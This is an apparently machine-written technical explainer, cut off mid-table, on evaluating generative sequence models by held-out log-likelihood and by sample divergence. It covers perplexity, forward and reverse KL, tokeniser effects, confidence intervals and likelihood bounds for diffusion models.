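# Evaluating generative sequence models by held-out log-likelihood and by divergence between samples and test data

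## The two measurements and the quantities behind them

A generative sequence model is a probability distribution over sequences of discrete symbols, such as characters or word fragments in text, tokens in source code, or amino acids in a protein. Most such models can also generate new sequences. People evaluate these models with two measurements. Held-out log-likelihood is the average log-probability that the model assigns to real sequences excluded from training. Sample divergence measures how far the statistics of the model's generated sequences are from those of real test data. Papers often report both, but the two measurements concern different distributions and respond to different errors.

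### How a sequence model assigns probabilities and draws samples

The commonest kind of text model, the autoregressive model, builds the probability of a whole sequence out of next-symbol probabilities. The chain rule of probability permits this for any distribution M:

M(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = M(x₁) × M(x₂ | x₁) × … × M(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the example of a model of spoken questions about restaurants that predicts each word from only the one before it. The probability of "i want english food" is the product of the probabilities that a sentence starts with "i" (0.25), that "want" follows "i" (0.33), that "english" follows "want" (0.0011), that "food" follows "english" (0.5) and that the sentence ends after "food" (0.68), which comes to about 0.000031. The last factor is needed because, without an end symbol, the probabilities of all sentences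 of any given length would sum to one, so the model would define a separate distribution for every length. In practice, everyone adds logarithms instead of multiplying, since the product for a long text is too small for a computer to represent.

Sampling uses the same next-symbol probabilities. The sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are these probabilities, draws a uniform random number, and emits the symbol whose segment contains it. It then appends that symbol to the context, computes the next set of probabilities, and repeats until it emits the end symbol. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) sampled by hand without computing any probabilities. He opened a book at random and copied a letter, opened it somewhere else and read until he met that letter, copied the letter after it, and repeated. The result is gibberish with the letter-pair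 frequencies of English.

### Four distributions

P is the source of the real data and is known only through the sequences it has produced. M is the distribution that the model defines. G is the distribution that the sampler produces, where the sampler is the whole procedure for drawing sequences, including its temperature, truncation and number of steps. R is a second, fixed model that an evaluator uses to judge the first model's samples, usually by computing their perplexity. *Beyond Masks* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, uses GPT-2 Large as R.

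*Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models that generate text by continuous diffusion, distinguishes M from G and points out that using the same trained weights for both does not make them equal. Treating them as equal is justified when the sampler draws every symbol from exactly the next-symbol probabilities of M, but most samplers in everyday use deliberately draw from different probabilities.

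Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, describe the usual modifications as functions that take one next-symbol distribution and return another. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable symbols. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of symbols whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold; according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), it has largely replaced top-k and usually follows a temperature step. Here is what each does to a made-up distribution over four symbols:

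| Symbol | M | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, threshold 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.50 | 0.685 | 0.625 | 0.526 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.247 | 0.375 | 0.316 |
| c | 0.15 | 0.062 | 0 | 0.158 |
| d | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

Under nucleus sampling, G gives probability zero to any sequence with a "d" in this position. A single such sequence in the test data makes the perplexity of G infinite, as Meister and colleagues observe of truncation in general. The perplexity of M does not change, even though the truncated sampler often produces better text than M.

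G can also differ from M by accident. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in models that start from a fully masked sequence and fill it in over many steps. The sampling code picked each symbol by adding random noise to every log-probability and taking the largest total. The noise has no upper limit in theory, but in 32-bit arithmetic it cannot exceed about 16.6. This cap favours symbols that were already probable, much as a lower temperature would. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the perplexity of the samples under a judge model from 31.24 to 126.11, and the entropy of the tokens within a sample, a rough measure of variety, from 5.17 to 5.66. Imposing the 32-bit cap on the 64-bit code brought the figures back down to 28.64 and 5.12, which shows that the cap caused the difference. Each figure rests on only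 eight samples, but the gap is very wide. M was the same throughout. Since people read low perplexity as good, the bug had made these models look better than they were.

Autoregressive models have a milder version of the problem. Reinforcement learning systems commonly generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two programs give the same token different probabilities even with the same parameters. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes these differences to low-level routines, the order of additions and numerical precision. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows them in the model Qwen3-8B, where the top-ranked token sometimes changes. Truncation can add another mismatch, because the probabilities that a sampler reports may not be those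 it drew from, as *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes for top-p. It is therefore risky to reuse log-probabilities saved during generation as if they came from M.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and perplexity

All the quantities below are averages of a logarithm. Base-2 logarithms give values in bits and natural logarithms give values in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. A model's log-loss on a sequence is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so a probability of 1/8 gives a log-loss of 3 bits.

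The entropy of P is the average log-loss that a perfect model of P would still have on data from P:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

The sum runs over all possible sequences x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a source that always produces the same output has zero entropy. For long texts, entropy per symbol is the useful figure.

Cross-entropy is the average log-loss of one distribution on data from another. For M on data from P it is:

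H(P, M) = −Σ P(x) log M(x)

A test set is a sample from P, so the average log-loss over it estimates this sum. Held-out log-likelihood is that average with the sign reversed. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) point out in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* that cross-entropy in bits is the average length of the data after lossless compression with a code that is optimal for M.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average log-loss per token:

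perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log M(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

with natural logarithms and N tokens. One can think of it as the number of equally likely options that would leave a predictor just as uncertain. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with a language of three colour words and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour one third has a perplexity of 3. One that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each assigns the text a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096, and the fifth root of the inverse is 1.89.

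### What a likelihood shows about the distance to P

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* credits to S. Kullback and R. A. Leibler, is the extra log-loss that comes from using the wrong distribution:

KL(P||M) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / M(x))

Cross-entropy splits into entropy and this divergence in two lines. Write log M(x) as log P(x) − log (P(x)/M(x)) and substitute:

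H(P, M) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log (P(x) / M(x))

H(P, M) = H(P) + KL(P||M)

The divergence is never negative. Since ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, −KL(P||M) = Σ P(x) ln (M(x)/P(x)) ≤ Σ (M(x) − P(x)) ≤ 0, where the sums are over the sequences that P can produce. So no model has a lower average log-loss on P than P itself, and only a model identical to P equals it.

H(P) does not depend on the model. When two models M₁ and M₂ are scored on data from the same source, it cancels in the difference:

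H(P, M₁) − H(P, M₂) = KL(P||M₁) − KL(P||M₂)

Held-out log-likelihood therefore ranks models by KL(P||M) and measures the differences in KL between them, up to the sampling error of the test set. Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 for the model that ignored context, 170 for the one that used the previous word, and 109 for the one that used the previous two. Taking base-2 logarithms of the ratios between these perplexities shows that the first word of context reduced KL(P||M) by 2.50 bits per word, and the second by another 0.64.

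We can't tell from these numbers how far the best of the three still is from P, because that would require subtracting H(P), which nobody knows for real text. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* notes that a loss of 7 means little to someone who doesn't know the best possible loss.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon calculated the uncertainty about the next character of English text, using a 27-character alphabet (the letters and the space). The uncertainty was 4.03 bits based on single-letter frequencies, 3.32 bits given the previous letter and 3.1 bits given the previous two. He then had a person guess letters with about a hundred letters of context, and used the number of guesses to derive lower and upper bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. He warned of considerable sampling error. Even if the bounds are correct, a model with the same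 context and a loss of 1.4 bits per letter could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8 bits above the lowest possible loss.

A model's average log-loss is an upper bound on the entropy H(P). Better models have lowered this bound, but the entropy itself is still unknown. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the average log-loss per character of four language models as the preceding text grew longer. On web text, the loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau, though for poetry it seemed to level off. The data are even compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character falls towards zero in long texts, so H(P) could be well below any loss a model has reached.

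### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. Forward KL, KL(P||M), averages over real data and is large when the model assigns very low probability to sequences that occur in the data. Reverse KL, KL(G||P), averages over the sampler's output and is large when the sampler produces sequences that the data do not contain.

Suppose that P gives A and B probability one half each, that M gives A 0.99 and B 0.01, and that the sampler is exact, so that G equals M. Then:

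forward KL = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) = −0.49 + 2.82 = 2.33 bits

reverse KL = 0.99 log₂(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log₂(0.01/0.5) = 0.98 − 0.06 = 0.92 bits

Forward KL is high because half of the real data are Bs, and the model's log loss on each B is 6.64 bits. Reverse KL is lower because it weights outcomes by M's probabilities, and almost all of that weight falls on A, a valid output that M produces too often. If M puts all its probability on A, forward KL becomes infinite, while reverse KL rises only to 1 bit. If M instead gives A and B a quarter each and puts the other half on a symbol C that P never produces, forward KL is 1 bit and reverse KL is infinite.

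The two directions can still rank real models similarly. In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) could measure both because they chose a known P. They sampled 100,000 small images from Image-GPT, which treats an image as a sequence of pixels and gives exact probabilities, and trained other models on these images as if they were real data. The rankings by forward and reverse KL agreed closely, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. But all the models compared had been trained for likelihood and none used a truncated sampler, so the result is little evidence that the rankings would agree when G differs substantially from M.

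Reverse KL cannot be computed directly on real data because it requires the probability of each model sample under the data distribution P, which is unknown. Sample-based methods have to use a measurable substitute.

### What each measurement needs

The simplest substitute is a table of order-k statistics, or k-gram frequencies, which are the frequencies of all runs of k consecutive symbols. In the sequence ABABBA, the order-1 statistics are 1/2 for A and 1/2 for B. The five overlapping pairs are AB, BA, AB, BB and BA, so the order-2 statistics are 2/5 for AB, 2/5 for BA and 1/5 for BB. Counting the pairs in a set of samples and in a test set gives two probability tables, and one can compute a KL divergence between them in either direction.

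Measuring the divergence between samples and test data doesn't require the model's probabilities. It compares G, the distribution of the samples, with P, the distribution of the data. Held-out likelihood uses the probabilities the model assigns to the test data, so it compares the model's distribution M with P and requires no samples. Changing the sampling temperature can therefore greatly change the divergence without affecting the held-out likelihood.

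People evaluate samples partly because some models, such as generative adversarial networks, have no computable likelihood, and many others have only a computable bound on it. They also do so because samples are what users see. Meister and colleagues remark that one bad output can leave a lasting impression, whereas users may not notice that a system can never produce a particular sentence. A good likelihood doesn't guarantee against bad outputs, since Theis and colleagues showed that likelihood and sample quality are largely independent when the data have many dimensions.

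## How to compute held-out log-likelihood so that models can be compared

To compute cross-entropy, an evaluator must choose which texts to score, how much preceding text to give the model, whether to score the end symbol, and what to divide by. Each choice changes the average loss, sometimes by more than the difference between two good models. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare perplexities only when the corpus, tokenisation, context boundaries and scoring convention are the same.

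### Choosing the test text

The data should be split by whole documents before the documents are cut into training sequences. If paragraphs of one article are in both the training and test sets, the model learns the article's names and phrases in training and predicts them easily in the test, so the test loss is lower than it would be on new text. For proteins, the equivalent unit is a family of related sequences.

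Some data come as a single long sequence, such as an animal's GPS track or a gene's codons. For such data, *Detection and Evaluation of Clusters within Sequential Data* (Van Werde, Senen–Cerda and colleagues, 2022) fits competing models to the first half of the sequence and scores them on the second. The difference between two models' log-probabilities for the second half, divided by the length of that half, estimates the difference between their KL divergences per symbol. Scoring the models on the half they were fitted to would favour whichever model had more parameters.

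Splitting by date as well, so that the test documents are newer than every model's training data, avoids two problems. A random split can put two reports of the same event on opposite sides. And a model whose training data end a year later than another's has an advantage on that year's events, even if it was not trained on any test document. But language models wrote some very recent web text, and a model may predict its own output unusually well.

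The next step is to remove duplicates. The web has many copies of licences, press releases and popular articles, so a split by document will put some copies in the training set and others in the test set. Comparing hashes of the text finds exact copies, and comparing the word sequences that two documents share finds near-copies. Duplicates within the test set are also a problem, because a page that occurs fifty times gets fifty times the weight and makes the sample look larger than it is.

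Training data can also contain the test set itself, a problem called contamination. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 nats per token on new text and 0.1 on text it has memorised. If 2% of the test tokens are memorised, the average falls by 0.058 nats to 2.942, which could reverse a ranking if the other model had not seen the same text. When the training data are public, evaluators can search them for long runs of words from each test document and drop the test documents that match. Short runs produce false matches on stock phrases, while very long ones miss lightly edited copies. When the training data are secret, people outside the company can't do this search and have to rely mainly on the date split.

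Developers should also keep a separate validation set for choosing checkpoints and settings. If they choose by test loss, the best of many noisy results will look better than it is.

### Context, stride and the end symbol

A model predicts better with more preceding text, so models should be given comparable amounts of text, which may mean different numbers of tokens if their tokens differ in length. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) compares a model that reads bytes with one that reads tokens of about 4.73 bytes each. It gives the first 8,192 bytes and the second 1,732 tokens, which is the same amount of text. With 8,192 tokens, the second model would have had almost five times as much text as the first. A comparison of complete systems can reasonably let each model use its full context, but the result then reflects context length as well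 as the quality of the training.

Documents longer than the model's context must be split into windows, and the stride is the distance between the start of one window and the start of the next. With windows of 1,024 tokens and a stride of 1,024, the first token of every window has no context and the next few have very little, so the loss is too high. With a stride of 512, the evaluator scores only the last 512 tokens of each window after the first, because scoring every token in overlapping windows would count most tokens twice. Every token after the first window then has at least 512 tokens of context, but the evaluation takes about twice as much computation. If a window contains several short documents, the model must not use one as context for another, unless the evaluator defines the task that way for every model.

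The end symbol needs a rule too. Suppose a sequence of 20 tokens has a total loss of 60 nats, and the end symbol adds another 4. Leaving out the end symbol gives 3.00 nats per token. Including it in both the loss and the count gives 64/21 = 3.05, and including it in the loss but not the count gives 3.20. The effect is negligible for books but large for short sentences, chat messages or peptides. Leaving out the end symbol also means the model is no longer scored as a distribution over sequences of every length. Rules are also needed for padding and for the first token, which some code leaves unscored because nothing precedes it.

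The final step is to add up the loss over all documents and divide by their total length. Averaging the perplexities of individual documents gives a different and much less stable number. If a document of 100 tokens has a loss of 5 nats per token and one of 10,000 tokens has a loss of 3, the total loss is 30,500 nats over 10,100 tokens, and the perplexity is 20.5. The mean of the two documents' perplexities is 84.2, almost entirely because of the short document.

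### Bits per byte

Loss per token is not comparable between models with different tokenisers, because they divide by different numbers of tokens. The usual remedy is bits per byte, which *Byte Language Models* (2026) computes as

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss in nats per token) / ln 2

The number of bytes depends only on the text, so this ranks models by their total loss on it. Here are two models where the choice of unit reverses the ranking:

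| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss, nats per token | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Bytes per token | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Perplexity per token | 18.2 | 24.5 |
| Loss on a million bytes, nats | 659,000 | 640,000 |
| Bits per byte | 0.951 | 0.923 |

B predicts the text better. Its perplexity per token is higher only because each of its tokens covers more text and is therefore harder to guess. Any other unit defined by the text rather than the tokenizer would give the same ranking. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) converts losses to perplexity per space-separated word, which readers may find easier to interpret. If the text had 6 bytes per word, the perplexity per word would be 52.2 for A and 46.5 for B.

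*Byte Language Models* uses a held-out set of 18,523 documents from OLMo 3's training data, which mixes web pages, books, scientific papers, code and Wikipedia. The overall log-likelihood depends on how many bytes each source contributes, so reporting each source separately is also useful.

Bytes are a poor unit for comparing loss across languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that the same content can take different numbers of bytes in different scripts. In UTF-8, a basic Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and a Devanagari letter three. If a model's total loss in bits is the same on a Hindi text and its English translation, its bits per byte will therefore tend to be lower in Hindi. With parallel translations, one can compare the total loss on each version instead.

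Bits per byte also doesn't remove the tokeniser's influence. An untrained model that gives all 256 bytes equal probability has a loss of 8 bits per byte. An untrained model with 50,000 equally likely tokens of 4.4 bytes on average has a loss of log₂(50,000)/4.4 = 3.55 bits per byte. Neither network has learned anything. The second loss is lower because the tokeniser was fitted to real text, so its vocabulary consists of common strings. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) measured this effect over a range of vocabularies. On English web text, the untrained model with the lowest bits per byte had a vocabulary of about 24,000. The best size was 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian, and for Chinese, bits per byte was still falling at 1.05 million.

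They conclude that bits per byte is not "tokenizer-agnostic", and prove that no measure can have all three of these properties: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models get the same score. Bits per byte has the first two but not the third. The third seems the right one to give up for ranking complete models by KL(P||M), since the untrained models above do assign different probabilities to the text. But when the tokenisers differ, bits per byte doesn't show which *network* learned more.

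Lower bits per byte may not mean better task performance either. Schaeffer and Koyejo took models trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenisers and correlated bits per byte on each benchmark's text with the benchmark score. The correlation would be strongly negative if lower loss reliably went with higher scores, but it was +0.02 for grammatical judgements, −0.22 and −0.28 for two programming tests and −0.30 for school mathematics. Noise explains some of this, because the scores varied across tokenisers only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as between repeated runs. Another reason is that the loss on the correct answer in a multiple-choice test has two parts. The first depends on the total probability the model gives to the listed answers, and the second on the share of that probability that goes to the correct one. Accuracy depends only on the second part, and changing the tokeniser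 mostly changes the first.

A tokeniser splits a string in one standard way, but a model usually gives some probability to other splits too, and the string's probability is the sum over all of them. Nearly all published figures score only the standard split, which slightly overstates the loss. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the exact sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a difficult search problem. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated the sum by sampling and found that log-likelihood changed by no more than 0.5% in most cases, though by more for text with long, complex words. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021), by contrast, reports significant gaps, especially on text unlike the training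 data. In the worked case, B's loss is 2.9% lower than A's, so a correction of 0.5% would not change their order.

### Uncertainty in the difference

A test set is a sample, and another sample from the same source would give a different loss. A comparison should use the uncertainty of the difference between the models' losses, which is usually much smaller than the uncertainty of either loss. This is because two competent models mostly have high losses on the same documents and low losses on the same documents, and subtracting the losses document by document removes that shared variation.

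Suppose there are 1,000 documents of similar length, each model's loss varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per token, and the difference between the models varies with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error of the mean difference is:

paired: 0.05 / √1000 = 0.0016

unpaired: √(0.5²/1000 + 0.5²/1000) = 0.022

A difference of 0.01 nats is more than six standard errors in the paired comparison, but less than half a standard error in the unpaired one. The unpaired comparison would need 200 times as many documents to be equally precise. If the models use different tokenisers, the differences should be computed per byte. If documents vary a lot in length, a bootstrap is safer. It draws 1,000 documents at random with replacement, computes total loss divided by total length for both models on that draw, and records the difference. After several thousand repetitions,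 the middle 95% of the recorded differences gives a 95% confidence interval.

Gao, Sun and Su (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison*, give the theory behind the paired interval. For n independent test items x₁ to xₙ, they estimate the difference between two KL divergences by

D = (1/n) Σ [log M₁(xᵢ) − log M₂(xᵢ)]

A positive D favours M₁. The unknown entropy of P cancels, as in the previous section, so D is unbiased and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. An approximate 95% interval is D ± 1.96 √(V/n), where V is the variance of the bracketed differences. KL is one of the f-divergences, a family of measures that average some function of the ratio between two distributions, and it is provably the only one that allows this cancellation. The others require estimating P itself, which is extremely slow when the data have many dimensions.

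Gao and colleagues checked the method on simulated ten-dimensional data where they knew the true difference. With 1,000 test points, the 90% intervals contained the true difference close to 90% of the time. Estimating each KL divergence separately and subtracting did not give trustworthy intervals. Kernel methods, which compare sets of samples by their pairwise similarities, gave valid intervals but detected fewer real differences. For about 50 items or fewer, or for very skewed differences, they recommend a correction called an Edgeworth expansion, which adjusts the normal approximation for skewness and heavy tails.

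On real text, they compared versions of GPT-2 on the WikiText-2 test set, treating each line as one item. The largest version beat the next largest by 12.4 to 13.4 nats per line, and the smallest by 67.8 to 71.6. Under the paper's own definition, the signs of these intervals in the published table would favour the smaller models, but the perplexities and the discussion make clear that the largest model did better. The benefit of pairing is clearest in the comparison between the largest model and a copy of it in 16-bit arithmetic. The interval ran from −0.002 to 0.008 nats per line, so any loss of quality from the lower precision is tiny.

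They also scored the reference answers to TriviaQA questions, given the questions. Llama3-8B beat Mistral-7B by 0.14 to 0.22 nats per answer. With a subset of 50 questions, only the corrected interval excluded zero. With 100 questions, both methods identified the better model.

The lines of WikiText-2 are not independent, because many come from the same article. Gao and colleagues argue that the estimate still approaches a normal distribution in large samples if the dependence extends over only a few neighbouring lines. But the simple formula for its variance leaves out the correlation between lines. With 20 paragraphs per document and a correlation of 0.2 between the differences within a document, the true variance is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times the naive figure, so the interval should be more than twice as wide. Using the document as the unit, which Jiang and colleagues also prefer, avoids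 this problem.

These intervals don't account for errors in the likelihoods themselves. When Gao and colleagues distorted one model's likelihood in the simulation, the share of intervals that contained the true difference fell from 91% to 84% with a small distortion and to 46% with the largest. Such errors are a serious concern for models whose likelihood can't be computed exactly.

### Models with only a likelihood bound

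Diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually removing noise or masks, are the main example today. In the continuous kind, the model first generates a hidden numerical variable z, and a decoder turns z into text. The probability of a text x combines all the values of z that could have led to it:

M(x) = ∫ p(z) c(x|z) dz

Here p(z) is the model's density for z and c(x|z) is the probability that the decoder produces x from z. The integral has far too many dimensions to compute. Evaluators instead choose a reference distribution r(z|x), typically the noise process from training applied to x, and average over values of z drawn from it:

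U(x) = average over r of [log r(z|x) − log p(z) − log c(x|z)]

To see how U relates to the true loss, note that p(z) c(x|z) = M(x) p(z|x) by Bayes' rule, where p(z|x) is the model's own distribution of z given the text. Substituting this gives

U(x) = −log M(x) + average over r of log [r(z|x) / p(z|x)]

U(x) = −log M(x) + KL(r(z|x) || p(z|x))

A KL divergence is never negative, so U is at least as large as the true loss, and the two are equal only if the reference matches the model's own distribution of z. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so a gap of 0.1 nats per token makes the reported perplexity about 10.5% too high.

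The gap is the reason that two bounds cannot rank two models. The difference between the bounds is the difference between the true losses plus the difference between the gaps, and only the sum is visible. Jiang and colleagues prove the point by construction, with two pairs of models that report identical bounds:

| | True loss | Gap | Reported bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair 1, model A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
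| Pair 1, model B | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Pair 2, model A | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Pair 2, model B | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

A is better in pair 1 and B is better in pair 2. These models are artificial, so they don't show that any published ranking is wrong. But Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, call comparisons of bounds unreliable for diffusion language models, because the models differ in their hidden variables and so in their gaps. Running the same evaluation code on both models doesn't remove this problem, since the gap also depends on the trained model.

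An upper bound on a model's loss can still show that the model is better than one whose loss is known exactly, but it can't show that the model is worse. Suppose an autoregressive model has an exact loss of 3.00 and a diffusion model has an upper bound of 2.95 on the same text under the same scoring rules. The diffusion model is better, because its true loss is at most 2.95. If its bound were 3.10, its true loss might be 3.09 or 2.80, so we couldn't tell which model is better.

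One might hope to find out how large the gap is by trying other references. Any real improvement from a new reference shows that the old gap was at least that large, but a failure to improve shows little. Jiang and colleagues tried this on LangFlow, a continuous diffusion model, by changing only the width of the Gaussian noise in the reference. Of the seven widths they tried on a calibration set, the default was best. On 256 other sequences, a width 1% smaller raised the bound from a perplexity of 34.73 to 37.45. This looks like evidence that the default is almost perfect, but it isn't. If the model's own distribution of z is a Gaussian of standard deviation σ in D dimensions, with its centre a distance δ from the centre of the reference, and ρ is the width of the reference relative to σ, then the gap is

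δ²/(2σ²) + (D/2)(ρ² − 1 − 2 ln ρ)

The best width is ρ = 1 whatever the value of δ, so the search can't detect an error in the centre. For LangFlow's 768 dimensions per token, the width term predicts a rise of 0.077 nats per token at ρ = 0.99, close to the measured 0.075.

### Importance weighting and noisy weights

We can tighten the bound without finding a better reference. For each z drawn from r, define the weight w = p(z) c(x|z) / r(z|x), whose average over r is exactly M(x). The ordinary bound averages −log w, which gives a larger value than −log of the average weight. Averaging N weights before taking the logarithm removes part of this excess.

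For example, let w be 0.01 or 0.03 with equal probability, so that M(x) = 0.02 and the true loss is 3.912 nats. The single-draw bound is the mean of 4.605 and 3.507, which is 4.056. With two draws, the average weight is 0.01 a quarter of the time, 0.02 half of the time and 0.03 a quarter of the time, so the bound is 3.984. In expectation, the bound never rises as N grows, and under mild conditions it converges to the true loss. The weights have to be for whole sequences, because averaging token by token estimates a different quantity. Using the same N for two models doesn't make the gaps between their bounds and their true losses equal.

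All this assumes exact weights. In continuous models, p(z) comes from a numerical integration with random probes, so each log-weight contains noise. Jiang and colleagues show that noise can make the bound appear to tighten even if the noise averages to zero. Suppose the noise adds or subtracts 1 from the log-weight with equal probability. The weight is then multiplied by 2.718 or 0.368, which is 1.543 on average, so the likelihood looks too high. With Gaussian noise of variance v and a reference that already matches perfectly, the estimate starts at the true loss for N = 1 and falls towards a value v/2 below it as N grows. A standard deviation of 10 nats on a sequence of 1,024 tokens would eventually lower the loss per token by 0.049 nats and the perplexity by nearly 5%.

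An estimated bound can therefore fall below the true loss, so a model that appears to beat an exact autoregressive likelihood may not be better. Coding errors and inaccurate integration can have the same effect even with one draw. A loss estimate that falls as draws are added is not evidence of correctness, because averaging positive weights in larger groups never raises the mean estimate, even if the weights are wrong. A more useful check is to hold z fixed and repeat only the density calculation. Averaging those repeats explores no new values of z, so any fall in the estimate must come from noise. Rerunning with more integration steps and higher numerical precision is also worthwhile before trusting a small improvement.

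### Estimating likelihood from samples

Older work tried to estimate likelihoods for models that could produce samples but had no usable probability formula. The original method drew samples from the model, placed a small Gaussian around each to form a smooth density (a Parzen estimate), and scored the test data under that density. Bengio, Yao and Cho (2014) improved on this method in *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models* by sampling the hidden variables instead of the outputs. They averaged the probability of the test example given each hidden sample and took the logarithm. On average, this estimate is no higher than the true log-likelihood.

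The estimator worked on a tiny model of handwritten digits with five hidden units, where 30,000 samples gave a log-likelihood of −180.71 and the exact value was −180.24. On a well-trained model of the same type, 150,000 samples gave −170, while a more specialised method gave about −64. For a deep belief network, the corresponding figures were −325 and −57. Good models concentrate their probability, so almost none of the hidden samples were relevant to any particular test image. The sampler also moved too slowly between regions. Bengio and colleagues proposed a variant that starts the sampler from the test example itself. This variant overestimated the likelihood but correctly ranked the 12 models they tried.

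Theis and colleagues advised in 2015 that researchers should generally avoid Parzen estimates. Importance weighting also averages over samples. If the reference r is the model's own p(z), the weight reduces to c(x|z), and the result is the estimator of Bengio and colleagues. Using an r that favors values of z suited to the test text wastes far fewer samples, and dividing by r corrects for favoring those values.

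## What a held-out log-likelihood tells you about a model

If model A has a lower loss than model B on a well-built test set, and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, then A uses fewer bits on average than B to encode text from that source. This conclusion doesn't extend to other sources, since a model that predicts news articles better may predict code worse. It also concerns only M, and a model with a good likelihood can still produce bad samples.

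### Dependencies of every length

The chain rule splits the divergence into one term for each position t:

KL(P||M) = Σₜ E[ KL( P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) || M(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ) ]

Here E is the average over texts from P. Each term compares the true next-token distribution with the model's, given all the earlier text. Using a relation between two tokens therefore lowers a model's loss, whether the tokens are adjacent or 5,000 positions apart, as long as both fit in its context.

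Suppose that every document from some source opens with one of 1,024 equally likely names and repeats it 2,000 tokens later. A model that predicts the repeated name with certainty saves log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits compared with a model that gives all the names equal probability, but this is only 0.005 bits per token when averaged over the document. A reader would notice if the name changed halfway through, yet the second model could make up the difference by predicting commas slightly better. Every dependency affects the loss in proportion to the bits it saves, which may have little to do with its importance to a reader.

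### Breaking down the loss

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of text. In this made-up test set, two models have exactly the same loss:

| Text | Share of tokens | Loss of A, nats | Loss of B, nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English web pages | 90% | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Source code | 8% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Welsh | 2% | 4.00 | 4.90 |
| All | 100% | 2.426 | 2.426 |

Model B's perplexity on Welsh is about 2.5 times model A's. B's advantage of 0.02 nats per token on English pages cancels this out in the overall log-likelihood because there are 45 times as many English tokens.

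An evaluator can find such differences by saving each token's loss along with its document, source and position, then adding up losses and token counts within each group. A group's contribution to the overall difference is its share of the tokens times the difference in average loss within the group. Confidence intervals should still use documents as units. With fifty groups, a few will differ by chance.

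Position in the document is one of the most useful ways to group tokens. If model A's loss keeps falling as the preceding text grows from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens while model B's levels off, A is using distant text and B isn't. Document length is another useful grouping, because long documents supply most of the tokens and can hide poor predictions on short documents in the average.

When models are compared on groups of tokens, each token's group should depend only on what comes before it. Suppose the next token is a digit 10% of the time, and nothing in the context helps predict when. Model C correctly gives digits a total probability of 10%, while model D gives them 50%. If we score only whether the next token is a digit, C's average loss is 0.33 nats and D's is 0.69. At the positions where a digit did follow, however, C's loss is 2.30 and D's is still 0.69. Comparing the models only at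 those positions would make D look better at predicting digits, when it merely predicts them too often. Comparing models only on the tokens that model A predicted worst is unfair to A for a similar reason.

### Why rare events can reverse a ranking

None of these breakdowns can reveal a failure on text that the test set doesn't contain. Log-loss has no upper limit, so a very rare kind of text can in principle add any amount to the true average. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, prove that, for this reason, no method can reliably rank models by KL(P||M) from a finite test set. Their proof uses two models that agree almost everywhere:

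| Outcome | Probability under M₁ | Probability under M₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₀ | 1 − η − ηe⁻ᴸ | 1 − η − ηe⁻ᴸ |
| x₁ | ηe⁻ᴸ | η |
| x₂ | η | ηe⁻ᴸ |

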